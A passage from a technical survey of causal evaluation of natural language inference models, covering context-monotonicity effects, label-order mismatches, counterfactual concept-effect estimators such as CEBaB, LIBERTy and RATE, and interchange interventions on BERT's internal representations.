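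TCE under the correct rule = 1 − *d*;

TCE under the upward-only rule = 0.84(1 − *d*) + 0.16*d*.

| Model | Expected, upward-only rule | Expected, correct rule | Measured TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| BART | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa, four datasets | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| InfoBERT | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa + HELP | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| BART + HELP | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

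RoBERTa and BART fit the upward-only rule before HELP training and are closer to the correct rule afterwards. For the two models with more varied training, the word-pair results do not distinguish between the two rules, but the low context TCEs do, since a model that followed the correct rule would change its prediction far more often. Some words are harder than others, so real errors are not random, and small differences in this table mean little. The calculation also shows that RoBERTa's use of contexts could account for roughly a third of its gain. At *d* = 0.343, switching from the upward-only rule to the correct one would raise the word-pair TCE by about 0.05, compared with the measured increase of 0.141.

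Accuracy on NLI-XY fits the same explanation. Rozanova and colleagues report 59.0% for RoBERTa and 60.6% for BART before HELP training, close to the 60.2% that the upward-only rule would score on the test portion. They do not say which portion they used, but the test portion matches best, since the rule would score 62.5% on the training portion and 68.1% on the development portion. A model that always answered "non-entailment" would score almost the same, but the word-pair TCEs rule that out.

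Accuracy can also reveal the upward-only rule if researchers report it separately for upward and downward contexts. On MoNLI, whose downward contexts all involve negation, Rozanova and colleagues found that RoBERTa was right on 95.2% of the upward pairs and 5.3% of the downward ones. Such consistent errors show that it ignores the negation. After HELP training, it was right on 94.7% and 98.7%, respectively. The context effects therefore confirm a failure that a well-designed test set had already revealed. They also allow a direct comparison between changes of meaning and changes of wording, which separate accuracy scores do not.

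### Benchmark accuracy

All accuracies in the next table use two labels. The MNLI column covers pairs from the same genres as the training data, and the ANLI column covers the first of ANLI's three rounds.

| Model | SNLI | MNLI | ANLI | TCE of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.766 | 0.620 | 0.567 | 0.468 |
| BERT + HELP | 0.757 | 0.627 | 0.505 | 0.485 |
| RoBERTa | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.614 | 0.081 |
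| RoBERTa + HELP | 0.738 | 0.668 | 0.565 | 0.828 |
| BART | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.596 | 0.130 |
| BART + HELP | 0.727 | 0.802 | 0.538 | 0.791 |
| RoBERTa, four datasets | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.810 | 0.093 |
| InfoBERT | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.176 |

InfoBERT has the highest accuracy on every benchmark in the study, yet it changes its prediction on fewer than a fifth of the pairs where a new context reverses the gold label. Benchmarks with hardly any downward inferences, such as MNLI, can't reveal this weakness. ANLI's deliberately difficult pairs don't reveal it either, since the two models trained on ANLI score well above the others there but still respond little to context.

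HELP training had the opposite result. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 0.931 to 0.738, only about seven points above always answering "non-entailment". Its accuracy on MNLI was 0.668, hardly better than the score of about 65% from always giving that answer. The original model would have been better for general NLI, despite its poor context TCE.

Much of the drop in benchmark scores is more likely to come from the order of training than from discouraging shortcuts, which Rozanova and colleagues suggest may lower scores however it is done. When Yanaka and colleagues, who created *HELP*, trained BERT on MNLI and HELP together, its three-label accuracy on MNLI fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. They suggest that the much larger MNLI dataset acted as a buffer. Rozanova and colleagues instead took models that had already been trained and trained them further on HELP alone, so nothing in that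 second stage preserved what the models had learned about other kinds of inference.

The exact size of the loss is uncertain. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* reports 82.7% accuracy on MNLI for a RoBERTa model with the same training, compared with 66.8% in the later study. The two studies agree closely on SNLI (74.4% and 73.8%). The earlier study also added a training stage in which RoBERTa learned to classify contexts as upward or downward. With this stage, accuracy on SNLI was 82.3%, and accuracy on MED was only one point lower than with HELP alone. The loss in benchmark accuracy that comes with better context sensitivity therefore depends on the training procedure.

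Training on HELP raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the downward pairs in MED from 25.8% to 86.3%, but lowered its accuracy on the upward pairs from 82.1% to 64.5%. Yanaka and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained BERT on 5,000 HELP pairs and varied the share of downward pairs. When that share was above half, BERT did better on downward inferences than on upward ones. A context TCE cannot show such an imbalance, because each of its comparisons includes one upward and one downward context.

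### Beside the probes

The probing study covers six of the eight models. For each feature, Rozanova and colleagues trained 20 linear probes of varying complexity on the model's final-layer representation of the two inserted terms. The table gives the accuracy of the probe that most outperformed its control task, along with the differences between TCE and DCE. Always choosing the most common value would score about 51% for monotonicity and 40% for the relation on the test portion.

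| Model | Monotonicity probe | Relation probe | NLI-XY accuracy | Context: TCE − DCE | Word pair: TCE − DCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 59% | 84% | 59.0% | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa + HELP | 84% | 76% | 80.7% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| BART | 70% | 64% | 60.6% | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| BART + HELP | 73% | 70% | 79.3% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| BERT | 73% | 51% | 49.1% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| BERT + HELP | 73% | 51% | 44.8% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

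For RoBERTa, the monotonicity probe and the context effects agree. Training on HELP made monotonicity much easier to read from the model's representations, and its predictions began to depend on the context. The probing study concludes that better representation of monotonicity goes with better performance.

BART is an exception, because its monotonicity probe improved only from 70% to 73% while its context TCE rose from 0.130 to 0.791. Before HELP training, BART's representations contained almost as much readable information about monotonicity as after it, but its predictions hardly reflected that information. HELP changed BART's behaviour about as much as RoBERTa's, which a reader with only the probe results would not have expected.

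RoBERTa's score on the relation probe fell from 84% to 76% after HELP training, although both word-pair effects improved. The probe's position partly explains this drop. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, trained probes on the single vector passed to the model's final classifier. There, the relation score hardly changed (80.4% before HELP and 80.6% after), while the monotonicity score rose from 75.4% to 87.7%. Monotonicity was fairly easy to read from this vector even before HELP, when RoBERTa's predictions ignored the context.

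That study also includes a RoBERTa model fine-tuned in two stages. Its relation probe scored 62.7%, about 18 points lower than the probe for the model trained on HELP alone, but both models labelled about 80% of NLI-XY correctly. A linear probe's score is evidently a poor guide to how well a model uses the relation. A more direct test is to remove the feature from the vector and see whether the predictions change.

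BERT seems to be another model with a feature that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. The monotonicity probe scored 73% on the inserted terms and 81% on the classifier's input, yet BERT's accuracy on NLI-XY was lower than it would have been if it had always given the same answer. However, BERT's behavioural results may be wrong.

### Mismatched labels

Developers do not all number a classifier's output labels the same way. In the 2023 version of the causal study, Rozanova and colleagues warn that they may have misread the numbering of some models, and they encourage others to check the results before reporting them. In *Got random accuracy*, a user named chord describes a public RoBERTa model that numbers entailment, neutral and contradiction in the reverse of the usual order. According to Hugging Face's *textattack bert base MNLI fixed*, a similar mismatch gave a BERT model 7% accuracy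 on MNLI, which rose to 84.4% after correction.

The results for SNLI-trained BERT look suspicious. Its two-label accuracy on SNLI is 76.6%, while Hugging Face's *BERT Base fine tuned on SNLI* lists a three-label accuracy of 90.9% for another model with the same architecture and training data. Merging neutral and contradiction into one label cannot lower a model's accuracy, because confusing the two no longer counts as an error. On MNLI, the BERT model in the causal study scores 62.0%, which is lower than always giving the same answer would score.

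In *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions*, Rozanova and colleagues report an even lower SNLI accuracy, 40.8%, for a BERT model with the same name. Swapping entailment with one of the other labels would produce a figure in that region, because even a perfect model would then appear right only on the third label, about a third of the pairs. That mistake does not explain the later figure of 0.766, whose cause remains unclear.

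A label mismatch would distort the causal effects as well as the accuracy. If researchers read contradiction as entailment, a change from entailment to neutral counts as no change, because both labels are treated as "non-entailment". A change from neutral to contradiction counts as a change, even though both labels are actually non-entailment. The BERT rows should therefore carry little weight until someone repeats the measurements with a verified label order. RoBERTa and BART scored above 93% on SNLI and MNLI before HELP training, which would hardly be possible if their labels had been misread.

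### Sampling error and familiar contexts

RoBERTa's context TCE is 0.027 lower than its DCE, but a gap of this size is no reason to think that the model responds less to changes of meaning than to changes of wording. If each of the 400 seeds counts as only one observation, the 95% margin for the difference is about ±0.04, so the gap could be due to chance. If the correlation within a seed were 0.2, the margin would shrink to about ±0.02, which is smaller than the gap, but Rozanova and colleagues do not report the correlation. The two intervention sets also contain different mixes of word pairs, which could contribute to the gap.

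InfoBERT's gap of 0.049 is also within its margin when each seed counts once, so there is no firm evidence that it responds to monotonicity. HELP's effect on the context TCE is more than ten times the margin for both RoBERTa and BART. HELP also raises the word-pair TCE by about 0.14 to 0.15 for both models, well outside the margin of about ±0.06. It lowers the DCE of the words by 0.067 for RoBERTa and 0.074 for BART, only just outside that margin.

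The HELP-trained models may also have had an advantage on these particular contexts. The few NLI-XY contexts from HELP were not in the training data, but a program had generated them in the same way as the training sentences. Rozanova and colleagues found that the HELP-trained RoBERTa scored 97.6% on held-out HELP pairs and 78.2% on MED. The other contexts come from MED, which takes most of its sentences from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a source HELP also draws on. The precautions described in the probing study do not rule out that some MED contexts also occurred in the HELP training data.

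The MED results for BERT provide a partial check, because some of the pairs come from linguistics publications instead of the shared source. After training on MNLI and HELP, BERT was right on 69.5% of the downward pairs from publications and 70.3% of the crowdsourced ones, so familiar sentences do not seem to explain its improvement on downward inferences. On upward pairs, it scored 60.8% on those from publications and 83.6% on the crowdsourced ones. HELP training had lowered the first figure by 13.7 points and the second by 3.5.

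## Estimating concept effects in unrestricted text

Most NLI pairs don't fit a template, and no rule determines their gold label after an edit. To measure how a feature of such text affects a model, researchers need a counterfactual text, which is a version of the original where one concept has a different value and everything that doesn't depend on that concept stays the same. People or a language model can write the counterfactual, or researchers can search for an existing text that is similar to it. Alternatively, researchers can keep the original text and retrain the model to ignore the concept.

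Only two of the studies below test NLI models, one with sentence pairs that crowd workers revised and one with reworded hypotheses. The others concern tasks such as rating restaurant reviews, scoring chatbot answers and screening CVs, so their results may not carry over to NLI.

### The causal concept effect

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, use two quantities from earlier research. Let *f*(*x*) be the list of probabilities that a model gives to the possible labels of text *x*, and let *T* be a concept, such as negation in a hypothesis. The causal concept effect (CaCE) of changing *T* from *t* to *t*′ is an average over texts:

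CaCE = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*T* = *t*′)] − E[*f*(*X*) | do(*T* = *t*)].

The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) concerns one text *x* in which *T* has the value *t*:

ICaCE(*x*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *x*, do(*T* = *t*′)] − *f*(*x*).

The individual version still contains an expectation because one text can have several acceptable counterfactuals. The estimate is *f*(*x̃*) − *f*(*x*) for a single counterfactual text *x̃*, and the average of these differences when there are several.

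For a three-label NLI model, each effect is three numbers that sum to zero. Unlike the change-of-prediction rate, these numbers reflect shifts in probability that leave the predicted label unchanged. They also have signs, so opposite effects cancel in the CaCE, as they did in the signed measure that Rozanova and colleagues abandoned. Averaging separately over pairs with the same gold labels before and after the edit therefore makes more sense for NLI.

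If a language model samples its answers, *f*(*x*) can stand for their distribution. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that running the model again on the changed input is then enough to obtain the counterfactual. Other researchers reuse the randomness of the original run, which favours answers close to the original and would make the model look less sensitive to an edit.

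### Edits by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to revise 2,500 SNLI pairs. Some workers changed only the hypothesis and others only the premise. They wrote one revision of each pair for each of the other two labels and avoided unnecessary changes. Three other workers then checked every new label. The researchers settled disagreements themselves and discarded about 9% of the data.

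| Unchanged sentence | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Premise: An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man has no glasses. (contradiction) | The man wears glasses. (entailment) |
| The same premise | The man has no glasses. (contradiction) | The man wears bifocals. (neutral) |
| Hypothesis: There is an elderly woman in a crowd. | An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair. (entailment) | An elderly person in a crowd pushing a wheelchair. (neutral) |

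The instructions specified a new label, and the workers decided how to reach it. Some removed a negation, while others changed a number, replaced a person or added a detail. Averaging over all the revisions therefore mixes the effects of many concepts. Sorting the edits by type would help, but the negation edits would come only from pairs where a worker found it convenient to change the negation.

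Kaushik and colleagues measured accuracy rather than concept effects. Their figures for BERT show how much a model can lose when the label changes:

| BERT's training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and revised pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
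| All of SNLI, about 500,000 pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With full training, accuracy fell by 36 points on revised premises and by 16 on revised hypotheses. Shortcuts could explain the difference, because an unchanged hypothesis still contains its cues for the old label. For example, a model given only the hypothesis gives the same answer for the original premise and both revised ones, and exactly one of the three answers is right. If its accuracy on the originals is 69%, its accuracy on the revised premises must be (100 − 69)/2 = 15.5%, which is close to the 15.4% that Kaushik and colleagues measured.

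We can infer little from these accuracies about how often BERT's predictions changed. If BERT was right on 90.4% of the originals and 54.3% of the revised premises, it was right on both in at least 44.7% of cases, so its prediction changed at least that often. The true rate could be as high as 100% because the task has three labels.

Human editors' habits also show up in their revisions. When workers turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often, which repeats the link between negation and contradiction in SNLI. The revisions left few other obvious traces. BERT, trained to tell original from revised pairs, scored 64.8% for premises and 69.7% for hypotheses, compared with 66.7% for always answering "revised".

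In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) preferred experts to crowd workers. For ten datasets, none of them a standard NLI dataset, researchers who knew the task well made small changes to test examples, usually so that the correct answer changed. A contrast set consists of an original and its altered versions, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. Changing "Should uniforms be worn at school" to "Should uniforms be banned at school" reverses the answer. On this dataset, RoBERTa got 90.3% of the original test set and 85.7% of the altered examples right, and it passed 78.8% of the contrast sets. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the corresponding figures were 86.1%, 71.1% and 59.0%.

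The experts did not look at model outputs while editing, so the sets are not tailored to one model's weaknesses. But a few edits cannot cover everything near an example. According to Gardner and colleagues, contrast sets can show that a model fails to follow the correct rule around an example, but they can't confirm that the model follows the rule. They also recommend recording which phenomenon each edit targets. With that record, one could estimate a separate effect for each concept.

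### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Rewording a hypothesis without changing its meaning preserves the gold label, so researchers do not need to collect a new one. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, used such rewordings to test six NLI models trained on MNLI. They took pairs that a model had labelled correctly and used the language model Flan-T5-XL to reword each hypothesis. They kept a rewording only if the NLI model under test predicted that the old and new hypotheses entailed each other, and they collected five per pair. In a sample of 100, annotators accepted 99% as equivalent.

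For 12.9% of the MNLI pairs, at least one of the five rewordings changed the predicted label. The figure was 16.5% on SNLI and between 41% and 49% on the three rounds of ANLI. The average over SNLI and ANLI, weighted by the number of pairs, was 23.7%.

These figures count a pair as affected if any of its five rewordings changes the prediction, so they can exceed the average effect of a single rewording. For MNLI, the direct effect of a single rewording, measured as the average change-of-prediction rate, lies between 2.6% (12.9/5), if exactly one rewording of each affected pair changes the label, and 12.9%, if all five do. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that about half of the changes went to the opposite label, but they include every change away from neutral, which has no opposite. Among affected MNLI pairs, only about a fifth of those that began as entailments switched to contradiction,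 and about a third of those that began as contradictions switched to entailment.

The selection of examples affects the rates in opposite directions. The models' accuracy on ANLI was only 27–53%, so many of the correct answers there were probably guesses that any rewording could change. The equivalence check has the opposite effect because it removes rewordings that the model does not classify as equivalent, and these may be the ones it handles worst. All six models had been trained specifically for NLI. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, still lists larger prompted models as future work.

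### A model-edited estimate for one sentence pair

A language model can edit a text to change a chosen concept directly. Gat and colleagues use a causal diagram to write a prompt that specifies the concept to change, its new value, and the confounders to keep fixed. Estimating a direct effect requires keeping the mediators fixed too. In a restaurant review, for example, the model might change "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". Deleting the decor as well would change the reviewer's opinion of the ambiance, so the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of service.

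The same procedure can be tried on the pair about the man with glasses. The concept is negation in the hypothesis, so the edit should remove it from "The man has no glasses". Suppose an NLI model gives the original pair probabilities of 0.02 for entailment, 0.03 for neutral and 0.95 for contradiction. The table shows three edits that a language model might return, with invented probabilities in the same order.

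| Edited hypothesis | Negation removed? | Other change in meaning? | New gold label | Model's output | Effect on entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man has glasses. | Yes | No | Entailment | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | +0.92 |
| The man wears reading glasses. | Yes | Yes, a kind of glasses | Neutral | 0.35, 0.60, 0.05 | +0.33 |
| The man is without glasses. | No | No | Contradiction | 0.03, 0.05, 0.92 | +0.01 |

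Only the first edit makes the intended change. The second adds a detail that the premise neither supports nor contradicts, and the third replaces one negative expression with another. If the language model produced the three kinds of edit 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the average effect on entailment would be 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.71. The drop from 0.92 to 0.71 would look like weak sensitivity to negation, even though the NLI model labels all three edits correctly.

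Errors can also inflate an estimate. If the language model wrote "A person has glasses", the vaguer wording might itself raise the probability of entailment, since vague hypotheses are often entailed in SNLI.

Somebody other than the NLI model has to check the edits. If researchers kept only the edits that the tested model labels as entailments, they would discard the cases where it failed to respond, making the model appear more sensitive than it is. Even the clean edit deletes the word "no", a cue for contradiction. Changing the premise to "An older man without glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" instead makes the original hypothesis an entailment without removing "no" from it. A model that relies on the cue would still predict contradiction.

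### Rewriting twice

Language models often tidy up a text while they change the requested concept. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem for reward models, which score chatbot answers and guide the training of other models. Their solution is to rewrite each text twice and never use the original in the comparison. Let Re(*x*, *w*) be a rewriting of *x* in which the concept has value *w*, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let *R* be the model's score. For a text that has the concept, the estimated effect is

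*R*(Re(Re(*x*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*x*, 0)).

For a text without the concept, the estimate is *R*(Re(*x*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*x*, 1), 0)). The rewriter produces both texts in each comparison, so its usual side effects should appear in both and cancel.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose a concept that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewriting gives an estimated effect of −2 for the initial vowel. A second rewriting restored the vowel without the errors and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewritings gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the estimate from a single rewriting became more biased as the share of misspelled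 words grew, while the estimate from two rewritings stayed close to zero.

The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the side effects have the same distribution in whichever direction the rewriter changes the concept, and that they add to the score without altering the concept's own effect.

The glasses example can satisfy or violate the second assumption, depending on the rewriting. Suppose the rewriter changes "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses", as one of Kaushik and colleagues' workers did, and then to "The man wears no glasses". Comparing the two rewritings removes the effect of replacing "has" with "wears". But if the first rewriting is "The man wears reading glasses", the second will probably be "The man wears no reading glasses". The premise doesn't determine whether either sentence is true, so the gold label is neutral for both. For a model that labels everything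 correctly, the estimated effect of negation would be about zero, even though negation determines the label of the original pair. Such interactions are common in NLI, where one added word can change how negation affects the label.

### Matching and forgetting

Editing each text with a language model is slow, so Gat and colleagues also tried matching. They replace the edit with an existing text that has the desired value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original as closely as possible. For the review with the rude waiter, a match might be "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service". Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than editing, but it requires a collection that contains a close enough text. In NLI, both the premise and the hypothesis would have to be similar. SNLI has several hypotheses for each premise, but they usually differ in much more than one concept.

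In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) change the model instead of the text. They further train a language model such as BERT to make its representations less informative about the concept, while a classifier learns to predict the concept from them. A causal diagram guides the choice of training tasks. The estimated effect is the difference between predictions based on the ordinary and altered representations. Their experiments did not cover NLI.

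This method needs no counterfactual text, but it requires access to the model's parameters and assumes that the training removes the chosen concept and nothing else that affects the prediction. Removing a concept also differs from changing its value. For example, a model that has lost all information about negation will not necessarily treat "The man has no glasses" as "The man has glasses".

### Testing the estimators on restaurant reviews

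Testing an estimator requires reference effects obtained in some other way. For CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark, human annotators edited restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise. The reference effect is the change in a sentiment model's output between the original review and the edited one.

Gat and colleagues compared their estimators with these references for five sentiment models. The error combines three measures of distance between the estimated and reference effects, and zero is a perfect score. It was 0.28 for a small editing model trained on human edits, 0.30–0.32 for ChatGPT's edits, 0.52 for the best matching method, and 0.66 for choosing a random review with the right concept value. Averaging ten edits or matches reduced the error of every method. Adding the human edits to the collection reduced the matching error to 0.09, so the main limitation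 of matching was a shortage of good matches.

Gat and colleagues also prove that counterfactual approximations always rank concepts in the order of their true effects. They do this by showing that the expected prediction on an approximation equals the expected prediction under the intervention, which is not true of systematically faulty edits.

### LIBERTy

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, argue that CEBaB partly rewards language models for editing as people do. They replaced the human edits with texts generated from an explicit causal model:

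1. A program draws a value for each concept from its causes and random noise. For example, a nurse's age influences years of service.
2. The program adds a persona and a template for the structure of the text. GPT-4o writes the text from all this information, with its sampling randomness switched off.
3. To create the counterfactual, the program changes one concept and recalculates everything that depends on it. The noise, persona and template stay the same, and GPT-4o writes the text again.

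The three datasets have texts of 310–350 words on average, much longer than NLI sentences:

| Dataset | Text | Labels | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | None, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Patient's description of symptoms | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Applicant's personal statement | Three levels of quality | 998 |

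The researchers estimated concept effects for five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the generated data, and prompted Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without fine-tuning them.

The error distance has the same three components as the error in the CEBaB study. Order-faithfulness measures whether an estimator ranks two concept changes, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>, correctly for the same text. If *M* is the estimated effect, it is the share of labels for which

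sign[ICaCE(*c*<sub>1</sub>) − ICaCE(*c*<sub>2</sub>)] = sign[*M*(*c*<sub>1</sub>) − *M*(*c*<sub>2</sub>)].

A perfect score is 1, and choosing each sign by a coin toss would give about 0.5.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
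| Matching with a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a pretrained model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from internal representations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

All five matching methods outperform the language model's edits, reversing the ranking from CEBaB. Excluding Llama raises the edits' average order-faithfulness, but only to 0.54, compared with 0.78 for the best matching method. The choice of prompt does not explain the gap. Toker and colleagues describe their editing prompt as the best of four, although another had a slightly lower error in their comparison on CVs (0.54 against 0.57). The best matching method had an error of about 0.28 for the same models and data.

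Editing a text in LIBERTy is harder than removing a negation from a hypothesis. In one example, changing a nurse from a man to a woman also moves the nurse from a psychiatric department to intensive care, because the causal model links gender to department. A language model given only the interview has no access to this link. The matching methods search texts from the same causal model, so their matches reflect such links. The poor result for edits is therefore stronger evidence about total effects with hidden mediators than about direct effects of a change in wording.

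The advantage of matching also depends on the model under study. The best method uses a fine-tuned DeBERTa model to compare texts, and its error was 0.16 when explaining DeBERTa's predictions but 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o's. For GPT-4o on CVs, the language model's edits had the lowest error (0.43, compared with 0.50 for the best matching method).

The reference effects are exact for LIBERTy's own way of generating text, but they include the effects of incidental wording changes, because GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch. In the nurse example, GPT-4o also rephrased the nurse's first reply. Human checkers found that the texts expressed 94% of the intended concept values overall, but only 85% in the CVs.

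### GPT-4o's response to demographic concepts

LIBERTy also measures how strongly each model responds to a concept. The sensitivity score is the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The last column gives the effect built into the data.

| Concept | GPT-4o | Three fine-tuned models | Built-in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, CVs | 0.21 | 0.36–0.43 | 0.37 |
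| Age, CVs | 0.36 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.91 |
| Race, CVs | 0.42 | 0.52–0.74 | 0.64 |
| Gender, violence | 0.59 | 0.74–1.31 | 1.27 |
| Age, violence | 0.30 | 0.51–1.05 | 1.15 |
| Race, violence | 0.72 | 0.35–0.69 | 0.48 |
| Nursing licence, violence | 0.28 | 0.45–0.66 | 0.57 |
| Department, violence | 1.20 | 0.57–1.31 | 1.23 |

GPT-4o responded less than the fine-tuned models to gender and age in both datasets and to race in CVs. Toker and colleagues suggest that its developers reduced its sensitivity to demographic concepts after initial training. For race in the violence data, however, GPT-4o's score was the highest of the five models and above the built-in effect.

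GPT-4o's low scores could also have a cause other than deliberate training against bias. It responded just as weakly to a nurse's type of licence, which is not a demographic concept. The scores may be low because GPT-4o, unlike the fine-tuned models, was not trained on data in which licence, age and gender affect the label by design.

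## Interventions on the model's internal representations

Changing the text can show that a semantic feature affects a model's prediction, but not where the model represents that feature or whether the prediction depends on a particular copy of it. To find out, researchers run the model on a sentence pair, replace or delete part of its internal representation at some layer, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the prediction changes as expected for a change in that feature, the altered part probably carried the feature and later layers used it.

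In principle, intervening on the model's internal representations could also separate monotonicity from wording, which no edit of the text can do. Researchers can try to replace only the part of a representation that represents monotonicity, but first they have to find that part.

### MoNLI and a small algorithm

Geiger and colleagues took this approach in the study that introduced MoNLI, the dataset from which NLI-XY's single nouns were later drawn. MoNLI has 2,678 sentence pairs, half of them entailments and half neutral. In 1,202 pairs, the replaced noun is in the scope of "not", and in the other 1,476, no operator reverses the direction of entailment. Both nouns in every pair occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar words cannot explain a model's errors.

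BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, correctly labelled 94.4% of the pairs without negation and 2.2% of those with it. Like RoBERTa on the same dataset, BERT evidently recognised the relation between the nouns and ignored the "not". Only 38 SNLI training examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI to the training data, which has about 18,000 such examples, hardly changed the result, perhaps because few of those examples require the model to reverse a relation.

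The failure was easy to repair with fine-tuning. Geiger and colleagues divided the negated pairs into 1,002 for further training and 200 for testing, with different nouns in each group. "Dog" and "building", for instance, appeared only in the test. After fine-tuning, BERT scored 90.0% on the test pairs and 90.5% on SNLI, down slightly from 90.8%. An older model, ESIM, did better on the negated pairs (96.2%), but its SNLI accuracy fell from 87.9% to 56.9%.

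Success with new nouns suggests that BERT learned a general rule. However, every pair in the fine-tuning and test data contained "not", so a model that had learned to reverse every noun relation would also do well. BERT's steady SNLI accuracy is some evidence that it did not learn this, but the study gives no score for the MoNLI pairs without negation after fine-tuning.

To look for the rule inside BERT, Geiger and colleagues wrote it down as a short algorithm:

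1. Find the relation between the two nouns and store it.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the stored relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result runs from narrower to broader, and "neutral" otherwise.

This is a simplified version of the causal diagram for NLI-XY, with the presence of "not" in place of monotonicity. The hypothesis is that BERT also stores the noun relation somewhere and uses that stored value to choose its label.

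### Swapping a vector between two sentence pairs

BERT has 12 layers, and each computes one vector for every word. Geiger and colleagues considered 36 vectors that might encode the relation between the two nouns, one at each layer for each noun and for the marker that opens the input. Linear probes could recover the relation from 34 of the 36, so probing hardly narrowed the search.

An interchange intervention tests one place at a time. Take a negated pair with the nouns "trees" and "elms", and a second pair with "pugs" and "dogs":

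1. Run BERT on the first pair. "Trees" is broader than "elms" and the "not" reverses the relation, so the correct label is entailment.
2. Run BERT on the second pair, and save the vector at the chosen place, for example the third layer above "dogs".
3. Run BERT on the first pair again, but put the saved vector in the same place, here the third layer above "elms". The later layers continue from there.
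4. Make the matching change in the algorithm. The stored relation becomes "narrower", since pugs are dogs, and the "not" reverses it, so the algorithm now answers "neutral".

If BERT also changes its answer to "neutral", the model and the algorithm agree on this swap. They should also agree when the two pairs have the same noun relation, in which case the swap should change nothing. For a set of examples *S*, the requirement is

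Algorithm(*i*, with the relation from *j*) = BERT(*i*, with the vector from *j*) for all *i* and *j* in *S*.

Geiger and colleagues first tried a sample of swaps at each place. They then chose the third layer above the hypothesis noun and tested every combination of two MoNLI examples there, about 7 million swaps. Next, they searched for groups of examples within which every swap met the requirement. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. They do not overlap, so together they contain 245 examples, or 9% of MoNLI.

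The researchers calculated that if each swap had a random effect on the label, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10<sup>−8</sup>. That rules out pure chance, but a network's responses to swaps are never random in this sense. The researchers also selected the groups because the model and the algorithm agreed on them. The group of 98 involves only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms (narrower terms), so agreement there may not extend to other vocabulary. On the other hand, the search was not exhaustive, and BERT may store the relation in different places for different inputs. Evidence from 9% of the dataset supports little more than the researchers' conclusion that BERT "at least partially" follows the algorithm.

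### Causal abstraction and longer inferences

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) formalizes the method. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part.

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, which it may do by first adding *x* and *y* and then adding *z*. The partial sum is 3 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 9 for (4, 5, 6). To test whether a vector at some location in the network represents this sum, researchers run the first input but replace that vector with the one from the second input. If the vector does represent the partial sum, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If such swaps produce the predicted output for all inputs, that location acts as the partial sum.

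A second example shows why a probe cannot replace this test. A network receives *i*, *j* and *k* and computes three hidden values:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = *i* + *j*, *h*<sub>2</sub> = *i* + *j* + *k*, *h*<sub>3</sub> = *k*.

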